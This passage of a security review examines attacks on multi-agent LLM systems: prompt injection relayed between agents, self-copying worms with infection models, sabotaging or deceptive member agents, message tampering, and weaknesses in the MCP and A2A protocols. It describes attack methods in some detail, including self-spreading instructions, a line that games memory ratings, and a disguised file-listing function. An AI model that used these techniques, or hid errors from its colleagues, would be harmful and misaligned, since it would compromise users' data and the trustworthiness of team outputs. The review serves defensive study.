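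In a system that mixed models, with Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, the attack succeeded once in 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model paraphrased the planted instruction and left out signs that might have helped the orchestrator detect the attack. A company that pays for a strong orchestrator and uses cheaper models for the agents that read outside material would probably be safer doing the reverse.

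In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a failure that arises only between agents. They built a team of three agents on GPT-5.2 and protected each one with CaMeL, a design in which the model that plans an agent's actions never sees the untrusted material the agent handles. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the applicant database contained a planted instruction.

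The instruction did not change the plans of the database agent or the orchestrator. But the orchestrator put its summary into a message to the notification agent, which treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's instructions. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and then to the attacker's address. Each agent had kept untrusted data out of its own planning, but the data became trusted when it passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If agents can put tool results into the instructions they give each other, then in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source, some user request lets the data change what the team does.

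### What newer models change

In the closest test on recent models, Peters-Gill and colleagues attacked teams of agents, though without the false error messages. They took AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks, divided the tools for each kind of task among two to four specialist agents, and added an orchestrator to assign the work. They ran 949 attacked tasks with each model. Without the CaMeL defense, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

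That is a large improvement on fixed attacks. Claude Fable 5's rate may be low partly because it tends to refuse AgentDojo tasks even when nobody has planted anything in them. Low rates can also reflect limited capability. Only 2.1% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but it completed just 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out many of the attackers' instructions.

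Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a zero on these attacks does not mean immunity to stronger ones, and tests of agents on other attacks support this warning. In one set of results from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), where the attacks included sabotaging legal filings and redirecting privileged emails, planted text succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. *LivePI* (2026) reports overall attack success rates between 10.7% and 29.6% for five models. Text planted in a group chat worked on all five, which matters here because an agent reading a group chat is in much the same position as one reading its colleagues' messages.

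Attackers who can keep trying also get through. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% to 8.5%. A company could reasonably expect a current model to ignore the attack templates of 2025, but it has much less reason to expect this for attacks written for its own team of agents.

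### Spread from agent to agent

In the attacks described so far, the hostile text targeted a particular agent, such as one that runs code or sends email. Hostile text can also instruct each agent that reads it to pass it on.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early demonstration with teams of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The malicious text instructed each agent to drop its task, carry out a step suited to its role, and include the whole text in its output. One agent could then fetch private records, the next could add them to the text, and a third could write code to send them out. When agents saw only part of the message history, instructions that did not copy themselves rarely got past the second agent, while self-copying ones continued down the chain. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring the text, but the attack succeeded more often with GPT-4o because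 GPT-3.5 tended to garble the copy or fail to carry out its step.

Lee and Tiwari also had simulated townspeople, in groups of 10 to 50, chat in random pairs. One infected agent infected all of a group of 10 in about 5 turns and all of a group of 50 in about 11. The agents recalled only a few memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. The infection spread if the hostile text included a line that made the rating model give it the top score. Without that line, the text scored about 2 out of 10, the agents stopped recalling it, and the infection died out after three turns.

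Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, worked out when an infection dies. Their agents also chat in random pairs, and each keeps an album of recent images. In every round, half the agents ask questions and half answer, and a questioner shares an image from its album with its partner. The researchers optimised one image so that agents holding it would tend to pick it, share it and produce harmful output. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the probability that a carrier infects a clean partner when it asks the question, and γ the probability that a carrier loses the image in a given round. Then

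dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The first term counts new infections, and the second counts recoveries. N agents have N/2 chats, and in each chat the probability that a carrier asks and a clean agent answers is c(1 − c). Multiplying this probability by the number of chats and by β, then dividing by N, gives the first term, βc(1 − c)/2.

Early in an outbreak, c is close to zero, so 1 − c is close to 1 and the infection grows at a rate of β/2 − γ. Each carrier at first infects β/2 others per round and stays infected for about 1/γ rounds, so it causes about β/(2γ) new infections in total. The infection dies out if this number is one or less, which means β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise, c settles at 1 − 2γ/β, where infections and recoveries balance.

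Suppose β is 0.8. If carriers recover with probability 0.1 per round, three quarters of the agents end up infected. Doubling the recovery rate to 0.2 still leaves half infected, and at 0.4 the infection disappears.

Size offers little protection, because the time an infection takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If every contact infects and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. In a simulation of a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read images, nearly all were infected within 31 rounds. The simulation started with 1,024 infected agents instead of one to save computing time.

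A design therefore has to make hostile content less likely to infect the next agent, remove it faster, or reduce contact between agents. The threshold includes a factor of two because agents interact in pairs, and an agent can infect its partner only when it asks the question, which happens in half of the rounds. If each agent sends messages to k others per round, the same reasoning gives the condition kβ ≤ γ. With five recipients and a 10% chance of recovery per round, an infection dies out only if each message infects its recipient at most 2% of the time, a rate that would look good in tests of single agents.

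Memory affects recovery because newer images push older ones out of an agent's album. In one comparison, 78% of agents were producing the harmful output by round 16 when albums held ten images, and 54% when they held two. Where agents store hostile text permanently, the recovery rate γ may be close to zero until somebody intervenes.

### How well the equation fits real systems

The equation treats all agents as alike and equally likely to meet, but real teams have hubs, such as the planner in the expenses team. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an older finding that the threshold for a computer virus outbreak falls towards zero in networks where a few members have very many connections. In such networks, a recovery rate that looks safe on average may be far too low.

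The agents' roles also affect β, so a designer cannot determine it from a diagram of who talks to whom. In *ACIArena*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) held the topology fixed and changed only the roles. The same self-spreading attack succeeded almost every time with one set of roles and mostly failed with another.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how hostile text spread between OpenClaw agents in an isolated laboratory network. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations. They counted an attack as successful only if an agent wrote the hostile text into its own start-up file, acted on it after a restart and then passed it on. Attacks succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5. They tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Switching on OpenClaw's sandbox, which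 isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely.

The attack spread more reliably as a link or file than as text. When agents passed it on as text, each hop succeeded 74% of the time, and the message weakened as successive models reworded it, so that an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer. The rate was 86% for a web link and 96% for an installable skill package, because a link or a file arrives unchanged. Rewording helped the attacker in *OMNI-LEAK* by hiding the instruction's purpose, but it hinders a worm, whose text must survive many copies. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also uses stored files to carry an attack, in that case between different agent frameworks.

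Zhang and colleagues put their success rates into an infection model, assuming that each agent meets five others per cycle. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, about 95% or more of agents end up infected. If they clean up half, 37% to 58% do. By the same formula, operators would have to clean up between two thirds and four fifths of infected agents every cycle to end the outbreak. These projections rely on laboratory rates and an assumed number of contacts, but they suggest that cleanup alone is an unpromising strategy.

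Unsafe behavior may spread between agents without hostile text that copies itself. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents half-finished unsafe work, presented as their own or a colleague's, and told them to continue. Across four models, agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks and in 40% to 95% of tasks where they inherited unsafe work. The rates for inherited work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked directly for the same harm. The study measured one handover at a time and did not show unsafe behavior spreading from agent to agent along a chain.

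Wu and colleagues also looked for unplanned contacts. They started two copies of the working environment from a widely available tool for testing coding agents. The copies ran in separate containers for supposedly independent tasks, but the tool's default settings had put both on the same network. A program in one container could read messages from the other until the researchers switched off the second container's network access.

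## How much harm can one hostile member do?

An attacker who controls a member of the team has advantages over one who can only plant text. Planted text can't adapt, and it works only if its meaning is preserved each time an agent rewords it. A hostile member can read its colleagues' replies and try another argument. It can also do honest work for months and then lie about one claim. Its messages come from a colleague, and the other agents are supposed to act on what colleagues send.

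In experiments, one hostile member has caused anything from no measurable damage to almost complete failure of the task. The team's topology explains less of this variation than early results suggested.

### How an attacker comes to control a member

The simplest way to get a hostile member into a group is to supply it. A company that buys its policy checker from a vendor is trusting the vendor and its staff, and relying on the vendor to keep attackers out of its systems. The company may see only the checker's messages and not its instructions. An attacker can also take over the computer that an agent runs on, then rewrite the agent's instructions or change what it sends. A partner organisation can also bring its own agent. A supplier's billing agent that exchanges messages with the expenses team is a member of the group, but it works for the supplier.

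Researchers usually create the hostile member themselves by writing hostile instructions into one agent's system prompt, the standing text that sets its role, without telling the other agents. Yang and colleagues found that 42 of 44 security evaluations fixed the group's membership before the run began. The experiments therefore show what a hostile member can do once inside, but very little about how hard it is for one to get in or for the group to remove it.

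### Wrong work passed on

A hostile member can simply do its job badly. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first released in August 2024) compared two ways of simulating this. In one, a program intercepted an agent's messages and put mistakes into a fixed share of the lines. In the other, a model rewrote the agent's role description so that the agent would make its own errors and hide them. The researchers applied each method to one agent at a time in six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

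Performance fell most on code, by 22.6%, compared with 9.9% on maths problems, 5.4% on judging other models' answers and 4.7% on translation. With GPT-3.5, the two methods did about equal damage, 12.1% for inserted mistakes and 11.4% for the rewritten agent. With GPT-4o, inserted mistakes reduced performance by 11.3% and the rewritten agent reduced it by 18.2%. Huang and colleagues think that GPT-3.5 tended to lose track of its hostile instructions when other agents asked for corrections, while GPT-4o kept to them and hid its errors better. If so, a hostile member becomes more dangerous as its underlying model improves.

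Inserted mistakes are weaker because they aren't chosen to get past the other agents. Syntax errors, which look unlike ordinary code, did less harm than logic errors. When the share of corrupted lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did better because the errors became too obvious to miss. Some systems did better with inserted mistakes than without any. In one case, an obvious error led a second agent to ask for a rewrite, which also removed an older, unnoticed bug. A company that tests its team of agents with random mistakes is therefore mostly testing reliability. An attacker would pick mistakes that look like good work and, as in the earlier example of the five checkers, save them for the claims where they decide the outcome.

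In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested five teams of four agents, for education, law, finance, healthcare and news. They used ten models and six kinds of attack:

- a harmful instruction in the user's request
- a false claim of authority in the user's request
- planted text in what a tool returns
- one agent that sabotages the work
- agents that cooperate on a harmful goal
- two agents that contradict each other

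Only the sabotaging-agent attack tests a single hostile member. It succeeded in 20% to 70% of runs, depending on the model and on how the team took turns. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so ten-point differences between models mean little. Kavathekar and colleagues classed almost all of the failed attacks as unsuccessful attempts, not refusals, which suggests that the teams were often lucky or incapable rather than alert.

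The attack with cooperating agents succeeded much less often, in 3% to 13% of runs on average. In several runs, one agent completed its harmful task and the other failed, which lowered the score, so the result doesn't mean that two hostile members are safer than one.

### Near-total failure on some tasks, little effect on others

An and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Each of their 1,356 test cases pairs an ordinary task with one of 28 attacks and includes one malicious agent. The hostile content enters through that agent's role description, its messages or what it reads. A program wrote the attacks by generating variants, trying them on several systems and keeping those that a judging model rated as both harmful and inconspicuous. This makes them harder to resist than fixed templates, though nobody tailored them to a particular team.

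The figures below are the percentages of tasks solved without an attack and with the attacker trying to spoil the work. All agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Design | Code | Maths | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse (solvers and a critic) | 58 → 35 | 74 → 35 | 46 → 44 | 57 → 54 |
| AutoGen | 51 → 4 | 73 → 31 | 44 → 43 | 67 → 44 |
| LLM Debate (agents revise after reading each other) | 54 → 8 | 69 → 27 | 40 → 41 | 70 → 57 |
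| Self Consistency (separate answers, then combined) | 53 → 14 | 74 → 19 | 44 → 41 | 61 → 57 |
| MetaGPT (a chain of software roles) | 51 → 5 | – | – | – |
| CAMEL (role-playing agents and a critic) | 14 → 8 | 41 → 26 | 16 → 27 | 7 → 14 |

One hostile member nearly destroyed the value of four of the six designs on code, but made almost no difference on science questions. An and colleagues explain the coding results by the length and structure of programs, which make hostile content easier to hide. That doesn't explain the maths results, since the final answers there are short. The science and medical questions are multiple choice, and it may be harder to push a group away from an option that several members can reach by themselves, but the experiment does not settle this.

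Attacks meant to make the team do something specific, rather than just fail, also worked best on code. They succeeded every time against MetaGPT and LLM Debate, 95% of the time against Self Consistency, 48% against AgentVerse and 20% against CAMEL. CAMEL's low figure is weak evidence that it is robust, since it solved only 14% of the coding tasks when nobody was attacking.

Which member is most dangerous when compromised depends on the attacker's goal, so a designer can't protect the team by guarding one obvious member. In CAMEL running on GPT-4o, the most dangerous member was the critic when the attacker wanted to redirect the task, the agent that specifies the task when the attacker wanted to spoil the result, and the assistant when the attacker wanted to extract secrets.

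### Persuasion and borrowed authority

Debating agents are supposed to catch errors, so a hostile agent has to make its wrong claims convincing. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Amayuelas and colleagues, which found that the adversary's persuasive skill was crucial to a successful attack on a debate. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, agents noticed a bug in a program but accepted the same code when a comment said the bug had been corrected, giving more weight to the plain-language comment than to the code itself. Such comments could mislead all six systems.

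The expenses team could fail in the same way. A hostile policy checker might approve a forged claim and add that the finance office confirmed the exception on Tuesday. The planner would have to ask the finance office to verify that statement, but if it did this for every such statement, using the planner would save no time.

Longer discussion does not obviously help. In Huang and colleagues' two-agent CAMEL system with inserted errors, conversations that ended in working code took 8.9 rounds on average, and those that ended in failure took 11.6. The failures probably took longer because those cases were harder, and the extra rounds were not enough to produce working code.

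Falsely claiming authority is an easy way to persuade an agent. When Kavathekar and colleagues added a phrase saying that the user's request came from someone such as an administrator, agents took the harmful action in 78% to 82% of runs, averaged over the ten models. The false claim came from the user, so these figures do not measure one agent posing as another, but they suggest that agents accept a claim about who is asking as proof of it. A hostile member could likewise claim that a request came from the planner or the finance director. If one attacker controls several members, they can also coordinate through messages that look ordinary to everyone else, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence.

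### Altered messages between honest agents

An attacker who can alter messages between agents can achieve much of what a hostile member could, without corrupting any agent. To the recipient, the altered messages appear to come from another member of the system.

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) let the attacker control only the messages that one honest agent receives. The attacker knew the team's task but not its topology or which models it used. A separate model read the intercepted messages, judged how well its previous instruction had worked, and wrote a new one for the victim. The victim's replies then influenced the rest of the team. All the agents ran on GPT-4o.

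In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make the team refuse its task, which is a failure of availability, and succeeded 64% to 99% of the time. In the other set, the attacker wanted a particular wrong output. For programming tasks, this was an extra function, disguised as a safety check, that listed the names of the user's files. It appeared in the final program 73% to 99% of the time. He et al. point out that the requested program still works with the extra function, so the other agents have little reason to object.

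On multiple-choice questions, the attacker tried to shift the answer by four letters, from A to E or from B to F, and succeeded 41% to 93% of the time. The questions have only four options, so every successful attack produced an answer that does not exist, which a line of ordinary code would have rejected. The result shows how readily agents follow a strange instruction. A real attacker would want a wrong answer that looks valid, and the experiment did not measure how often agents can be made to give one.

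### True statements that mislead

A member can also deceive its colleagues without saying anything false. For example, a hostile mail reader might report that a supplier has sent twelve invoices this year, that the company paid all of them, and that the new invoice is for the usual amount. All of this is true, but the report leaves out that the new invoice came from an address nobody has seen before. A checker that verified each statement would find nothing wrong.

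Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, automated this kind of deception. They took real social media posts about six news events, including the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and the Germanwings crash, and used the posts known to be accurate to plant false or unverified rumours from the time. One model drafted a misleading account from the accurate posts, a second cut it into pieces and chose their order, and a third played the victim and rejected anything untrue. Fake accounts then posted the pieces among ordinary content, and an analyst agent read the feed and gave its account of what had happened.

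On average, the analyst adopted the false story 74.4% of the time across eight proprietary models and 70.6% across six open ones. Adding a second layer of checking to make the final decision did not help much. A majority vote of analysts still endorsed the false story more than half the time, and so did a judge model that could also read the original posts.

These numbers overstate what one member could do with this method, because the attacker ran a team of models and a set of fake accounts. When a single model composed the whole deception, the success rate on the *Charlie Hebdo* stories fell from 77.0% to 26.8%. However, the fake accounts had to compete with ordinary posts, while a member that summarises documents for its colleagues decides what those colleagues see. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

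Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable because they do more to connect the pieces, but the evidence is mixed. A 7-billion-parameter open model with reasoning training fell for 79.2% of the stories, compared with 67.1% for an ordinary model of the same size. Among the proprietary models, however, the more capable ones fell for fewer stories. The rate was 85.5% for GPT-4.1 nano and 65.9% for the full GPT-4.1, and it fell from 91.5% to 76.7% to 42.4% across three generations of Claude Haiku.

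### Does the team's arrangement matter?

In an early and often-quoted study, Huang and colleagues found that one hostile member reduced performance by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent oversees others that talk among themselves, by 10.5% in flat systems, where all agents talk to each other, and by 23.7% in chains. The order was the same for both models and both ways of creating errors, although the paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchy, 12.1% and 9.2%.

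Huang and colleagues attribute the greater safety of their hierarchical systems to duplicated work rather than to hierarchy itself. In those systems, several agents worked on the same sub-task and the top agent compared the results. In the chains, one agent wrote the code and passed it to the next. The expenses team has a planner at the centre but only one mail reader, so the planner has nothing to compare a false report with.

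Later studies confirm part of the ranking. In the message-tampering experiments, chains were again the weakest. Averaged over all tasks, both frameworks and both of the attacker's goals, attacks succeeded 91% of the time in chains, 84% in fully connected groups, 76% in trees and 71% in groups with random connections. However, the chains and fully connected groups had three agents, the random groups four and the trees six, so size may explain some of the gap. The gap also nearly disappeared for planted code, where attacks on trees succeeded at least 90% of the time.

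Kavathekar and colleagues found no real advantage for central control. The sabotaging agent succeeded in an average of 44% of runs under an orchestrator, compared with 47% when agents spoke in a fixed order and 47% when each agent chose who went next. An and colleagues found that designs of similar complexity differed widely, and they argue that topology alone is a poor guide. In tests with a malicious user instead of a hostile member, no topology was safest everywhere either. A designer can reasonably conclude that a chain without independent checks is a bad idea, but not that a hierarchy is a defence.

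The hostile member's role in the team may also matter. When Huang and colleagues corrupted the agent that gives instructions instead of the one that carries them out, coding scores were lower in both systems they tried: 25.3 instead of 29.3 in CAMEL, and 22.0 instead of 26.8 in MetaGPT. These gaps amount to seven or eight problems out of 164, so the evidence is suggestive at best. It does fit the way the agents work, since an assistant assigned to follow instructions is badly placed to question them.

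### When the other agents resist

Honest agents sometimes withstand a hostile member. They catch obvious errors, as the tests with inserted mistakes show, and they lose little when the hostile member controls little. Nakamura and colleagues write that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign their whole meeting-scheduling team, but the team's score barely moved, and they call the reduction not significant. The hostile agent could change messages on its own message board and misstate its own preferences, but each meeting had an owner who set its time, so the other nine agents went on scheduling theirs. A payment agent with the same freedom to misbehave could do far more harm, such as emptying a bank account.

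Better models probably also help, although the evidence is thin. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, is the newest model in any of these experiments and resisted selective truth better than the other 13. Current models ignore planted instructions far more often than those of 2024 did, but this may not help against a colleague's plausible but slightly wrong report, which contains no such instructions.

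Having agents challenge or correct each other's messages can restore much of the lost performance. Huang and colleagues tested a "challenger", an extra line in every agent's role description that allows it to dispute what it receives, and an "inspector", an additional agent that intercepts all messages, checks them and corrects them. In a chain of analyst, coder and tester, the team solved 76.2% of coding problems without a faulty agent, 43.3% with a coder rewritten to be faulty, and 75.0% with that coder and both protections. The paper's claim to recover up to 96.4% of the loss comes from this result, which is the best case and covers one system on one kind of task.

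In that test, the faulty coder did not try to evade the inspector, and the inspector was honest. An inspector that reads and rewrites every message has more power than the attacker in He and colleagues' experiments, who could change only what one agent received. If the company buys its inspector from an outside vendor, it may be giving a hostile member the best position for an attack.

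## Do today's frameworks and protocols provide for an attacker?

A company building the expenses team today would probably start from a framework, a software kit for assembling agents, such as LangGraph, CrewAI or OpenAI's Agents SDK. It might connect its agents to the supplier register and the bank through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for linking AI applications to tools and data. It could exchange messages with a supplier's billing agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for agents that belong to different organisations. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

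The current versions of the two protocols contain real protection against impostors and misused credentials, so the common claim that designers rarely build robustness into such systems is too harsh on them. The claim is closer to the truth for the failures in the last two sections, in which a legitimate agent passes on a lie or a stranger's instruction.

### What MCP requires

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "look up a supplier" or "make a payment". An MCP client runs inside the AI application and calls those tools for the model. The MCP specification distinguishes requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"), which developers can set aside if they have a good reason.

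*Tools* (2026), the Model Context Protocol's current rules for tools, places most of the firm duties on the server. The server must check its inputs, control access, limit how often clients call it and sanitise its outputs. The rules for the client, which stands between the tool's output and the model, are mostly recommendations. It should check results before the model sees them, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and keep a log. This arrangement is weakest when the server is hostile, since an attacker will not sanitise anything. Even an honest server will struggle to sanitise its outputs, because nobody has a reliable way to rewrite a document such as an invoice so that no model will mistake a sentence in it for an instruction.

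Human approval is also only a recommendation. The Model Context Protocol's general principles state that users must understand and consent to all data access and operations, but its rules for tools only recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and they do not prescribe any way of asking. An expenses team could pay claims all night with nobody watching and still comply.

Error handling that helps a model can also help an attacker. When a tool fails, the server returns an explanation with a flag marking it as an error, and the client should pass the explanation to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This works well for mistakes such as a wrongly formatted date, but the false error messages in the 2025 hijacking experiments exploited the same behavior. A program could use the flag to detect a fake error inside a document, because the document arrives as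 an ordinary result without the flag. However, the rules for tools do not require clients to make this check, and a hostile server can set the flag itself.

MCP is more cautious about how servers describe their tools. A server can label a tool as read-only, but clients must distrust such labels unless they trust the server. The defaults, listed in a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, are also cautious. They treat an unlabelled tool as one that may change data, destroy it and reach the outside world.

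The content that tools return has no comparable protection. It can carry labels for its intended audience, priority and date of last change, but not for whether to trust it. A proposal for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft on the Model Context Protocol site in April 2026. Unless a developer adds a marking, the text of an invoice reaches the mail reader's model with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it.

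### Credentials in MCP

MCP's access rules use OAuth, an existing standard that lets a user give a program a token that gives access to part of an account, without revealing the password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this optional, but a server that uses it over the web must check that each token was issued for that server, and must not accept or pass on any other. This blocks one kind of confused deputy attack, in which a server forwards a user's token to a second service, which accepts the token as valid and does what the server asks.

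Clients should request only the permissions they need, but they can end up with more in two ways. If the server does not specify which permissions an operation requires, the client requests everything on the server's published list, which is supposed to be short. And when a task needs another permission, the client requests a new token that covers the old permissions as well as the new one. An agent that works on many tasks in turn will therefore tend to accumulate permissions, and an attacker whose injection succeeds later can use all of them.

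MCP's designers added most of this after release. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version had no mandatory authentication for remote servers, since developers mainly used MCP to connect programs on one computer. The paper dates the addition of OAuth to March 2025 and the check on each token's intended recipient to June 2025. Servers could also send requests without a client's call, for instance to have the client's model generate text, which gave attackers another opening. Since the July 2026 version, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, servers make such requests only in reply to a client's call. The security company Akamai credits this version with removing several old risks, including session hijacking, but warns that developers can make new mistakes because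 applications now have to manage their own stored state and background tasks.

### What A2A requires

A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as supporters of A2A. An agent that uses A2A publishes an "agent card", a file with its name, skills, address and login requirements. Other agents read the card to decide where to send work.

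*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes two attacks on the agent card. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that work goes to the attacker. An attacker can also put instructions in the card's description of the agent's skills, which the client's model will read.

Version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card. The owner puts the card's text into a standard form and signs it with a private key. The client then fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even the address. The official software kits include functions for signing and checking, but developers have to connect them.

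The Linux Foundation advertises signed cards as a way to verify identity, but Ghumare explains that a signature protects the card's integrity, and the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A signature also doesn't prevent the second attack when the attacker owns the card, because the attacker can sign a card that contains planted instructions.

A2A protects agents' messages separately. An earlier version required servers to authenticate every request and left agents to obtain their credentials outside the protocol (Red Hat, 2025). A2A therefore does not specify who should get a credential or what it should allow.

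A2A provides more support for delegation. An agent that needs a credential or a person's approval can pause its task and ask. If the agent that assigned the task is working for another agent, each agent can pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone with authority. Pausing does not grant permission, and a credential obtained for one interruption does not automatically cover later messages. Credentials should be sent outside the chain of agents, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them.

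In the expenses team, the payment agent could use this to ask a finance officer about an unusual payment, but the officer would see an explanation written by an agent. If that explanation repeated a planted claim, such as "the supplier has changed banks", an officer who approved the payment would be relying on the attacker's evidence.

### Why authentication is not enough

Authentication establishes who sent a message, and a signature can also show that nobody altered it on the way. Signatures would defeat the attacker in He and colleagues' experiments, who changed messages between honest agents, unless the attacker could also obtain the sender's key. Authentication would also stop a hostile policy checker from posing as the planner.

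Signatures do not show that a message is true or who originated the request in it. When the planner told another agent to add a stranger's bank account to the register, a signature would have confirmed that the planner sent the instruction, but the payment would still have gone to the thief. A hostile policy checker can also sign "approve" with its own valid key. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, the notification agent was right about who had sent its message but still leaked the applicants' data.

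Authentication can make matters worse if agents check a message less carefully once they know who sent it. The agent that maintains the register needs to know that the request began in an outsider's attachment and that outsiders are not allowed to change the register, but the planner's credentials contain neither fact.

### What frameworks do by default

The evidence on frameworks is older and less complete. In the 2025 hijacking experiments, a web page could steer an agent that could run code in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT at near-default settings. The experiments do not establish how the current versions of LangGraph, CrewAI, Microsoft's framework or OpenAI's Agents SDK separate untrusted text, divide permissions or limit delegation, and these products change every few months.

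Some framework features meant for reliability also affect security. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes how LangGraph saves the state of a whole run at checkpoints, while CrewAI gives each task its own context and retrieves information when the task needs it. A checkpoint lets a team of agents resume after a crash, but it would also preserve any planted text that an agent had read before the crash. A separate context for each task may carry less hostile text forward, although retrieval can bring it back. The paper recommends treating every memory store as a boundary where the system checks what enters and leaves, but it analyzes designs and did not test whether either framework does this.

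Even when a protection exists, it may be off. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm in Zhang and colleagues' experiments once they switched it on. Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases, originally gave operators no way to make it check the host behind a request, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026). Google added a setting for this but left it open to every host by default so that existing installations would keep working. The Toolbox prints a warning when it starts, and the fix takes a minute, but operators who miss the warning remain as exposed as before.

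### What is running on the internet

Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for connected devices to find possible MCP servers on the public internet, then contacted each one and confirmed that 7,973 answered as MCP servers. Of these, 40.6% offered their tools to anyone, 29.0% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.5% used OAuth.

The first figure probably overstates the danger. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was an internal customer database that its owner had exposed by mistake, from which anybody could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

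Zhou and colleagues fully tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, for a total of 325. Nearly all had a flaw in how they let new client programs register themselves. But the researchers had excluded servers they could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls, so the sample leaves out many of the carefully protected servers.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a higher figure, finding that 380 of 414 audited servers (92%) lacked OAuth. Some of those servers required a token or key, but in cases the researchers reported to the developers, it was often predictable or empty. Across a larger pool of 640 servers, they counted 687 tools that required no login and appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run operating system commands. An attacker who can reach such a tool can call it directly, without tricking an agent.

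The two counts come from different samples, and neither covers servers inside company networks, where the expenses team's server would probably be. They show that many developers skip an optional protection, but they do not measure how many systems that handle money or private data are open.

### The October 2026 disclosures

In October 2026 Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, disclosed attacks on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software companies Weaviate and Rapid7, and the French and US governments. The work took five months, according to Infobae. In these attacks, one agent receives a hostile instruction and passes it on as an ordinary task, and a second agent carries it out because it trusts the first. Mohiuddin calls the technique "protocol pivoting" because the instruction enters through one system and exploits the trust built into another.

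The most serious flaw with a public record was also in Google's MCP Toolbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a mistake in ordinary code. The Toolbox cleaned the web path that a caller supplied, but then followed any redirect without checking where it led. An attacker, or a hostile prompt, could therefore make it contact a service inside the company's network that outsiders cannot reach. This made the Toolbox a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own access on someone else's behalf. Lutra Security's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) reproduces the record with a credit to Mohiuddin.

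Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and marked exploitation as unreported. A second assessment, which Intruder reproduces, scores it 6.1 under an older standard and assumes that the attack requires action by a user and does less damage. Google's fix restricts which addresses the Toolbox can contact, and versions 1.5.0 and later are unaffected. Rapid7's flaw scored 2.7, and the company has fixed it too.

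The official record does not mention agents relaying instructions to each other. It confirms a vulnerability that a relayed instruction could have exploited, but does not prove that an attacker could move from agent to agent inside JPMorgan Chase. The press accounts refer to systems "linked to" these organisations and give little detail about what Mohiuddin reached in each.

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers the technique a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. The technique does fit Siu and colleagues' definition. But the same article adds that the receiving system might have rejected the command if the attacker had sent it directly. If so, the trust between agents made a familiar attack more effective. Classifying the attack as prompt injection doesn't solve that problem, and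 neither does Google's fix. The Toolbox can no longer reach forbidden parts of the network, but an agent that trusts other agents can still ask it to do anything it is allowed to do.

### Relying on instructions to the model

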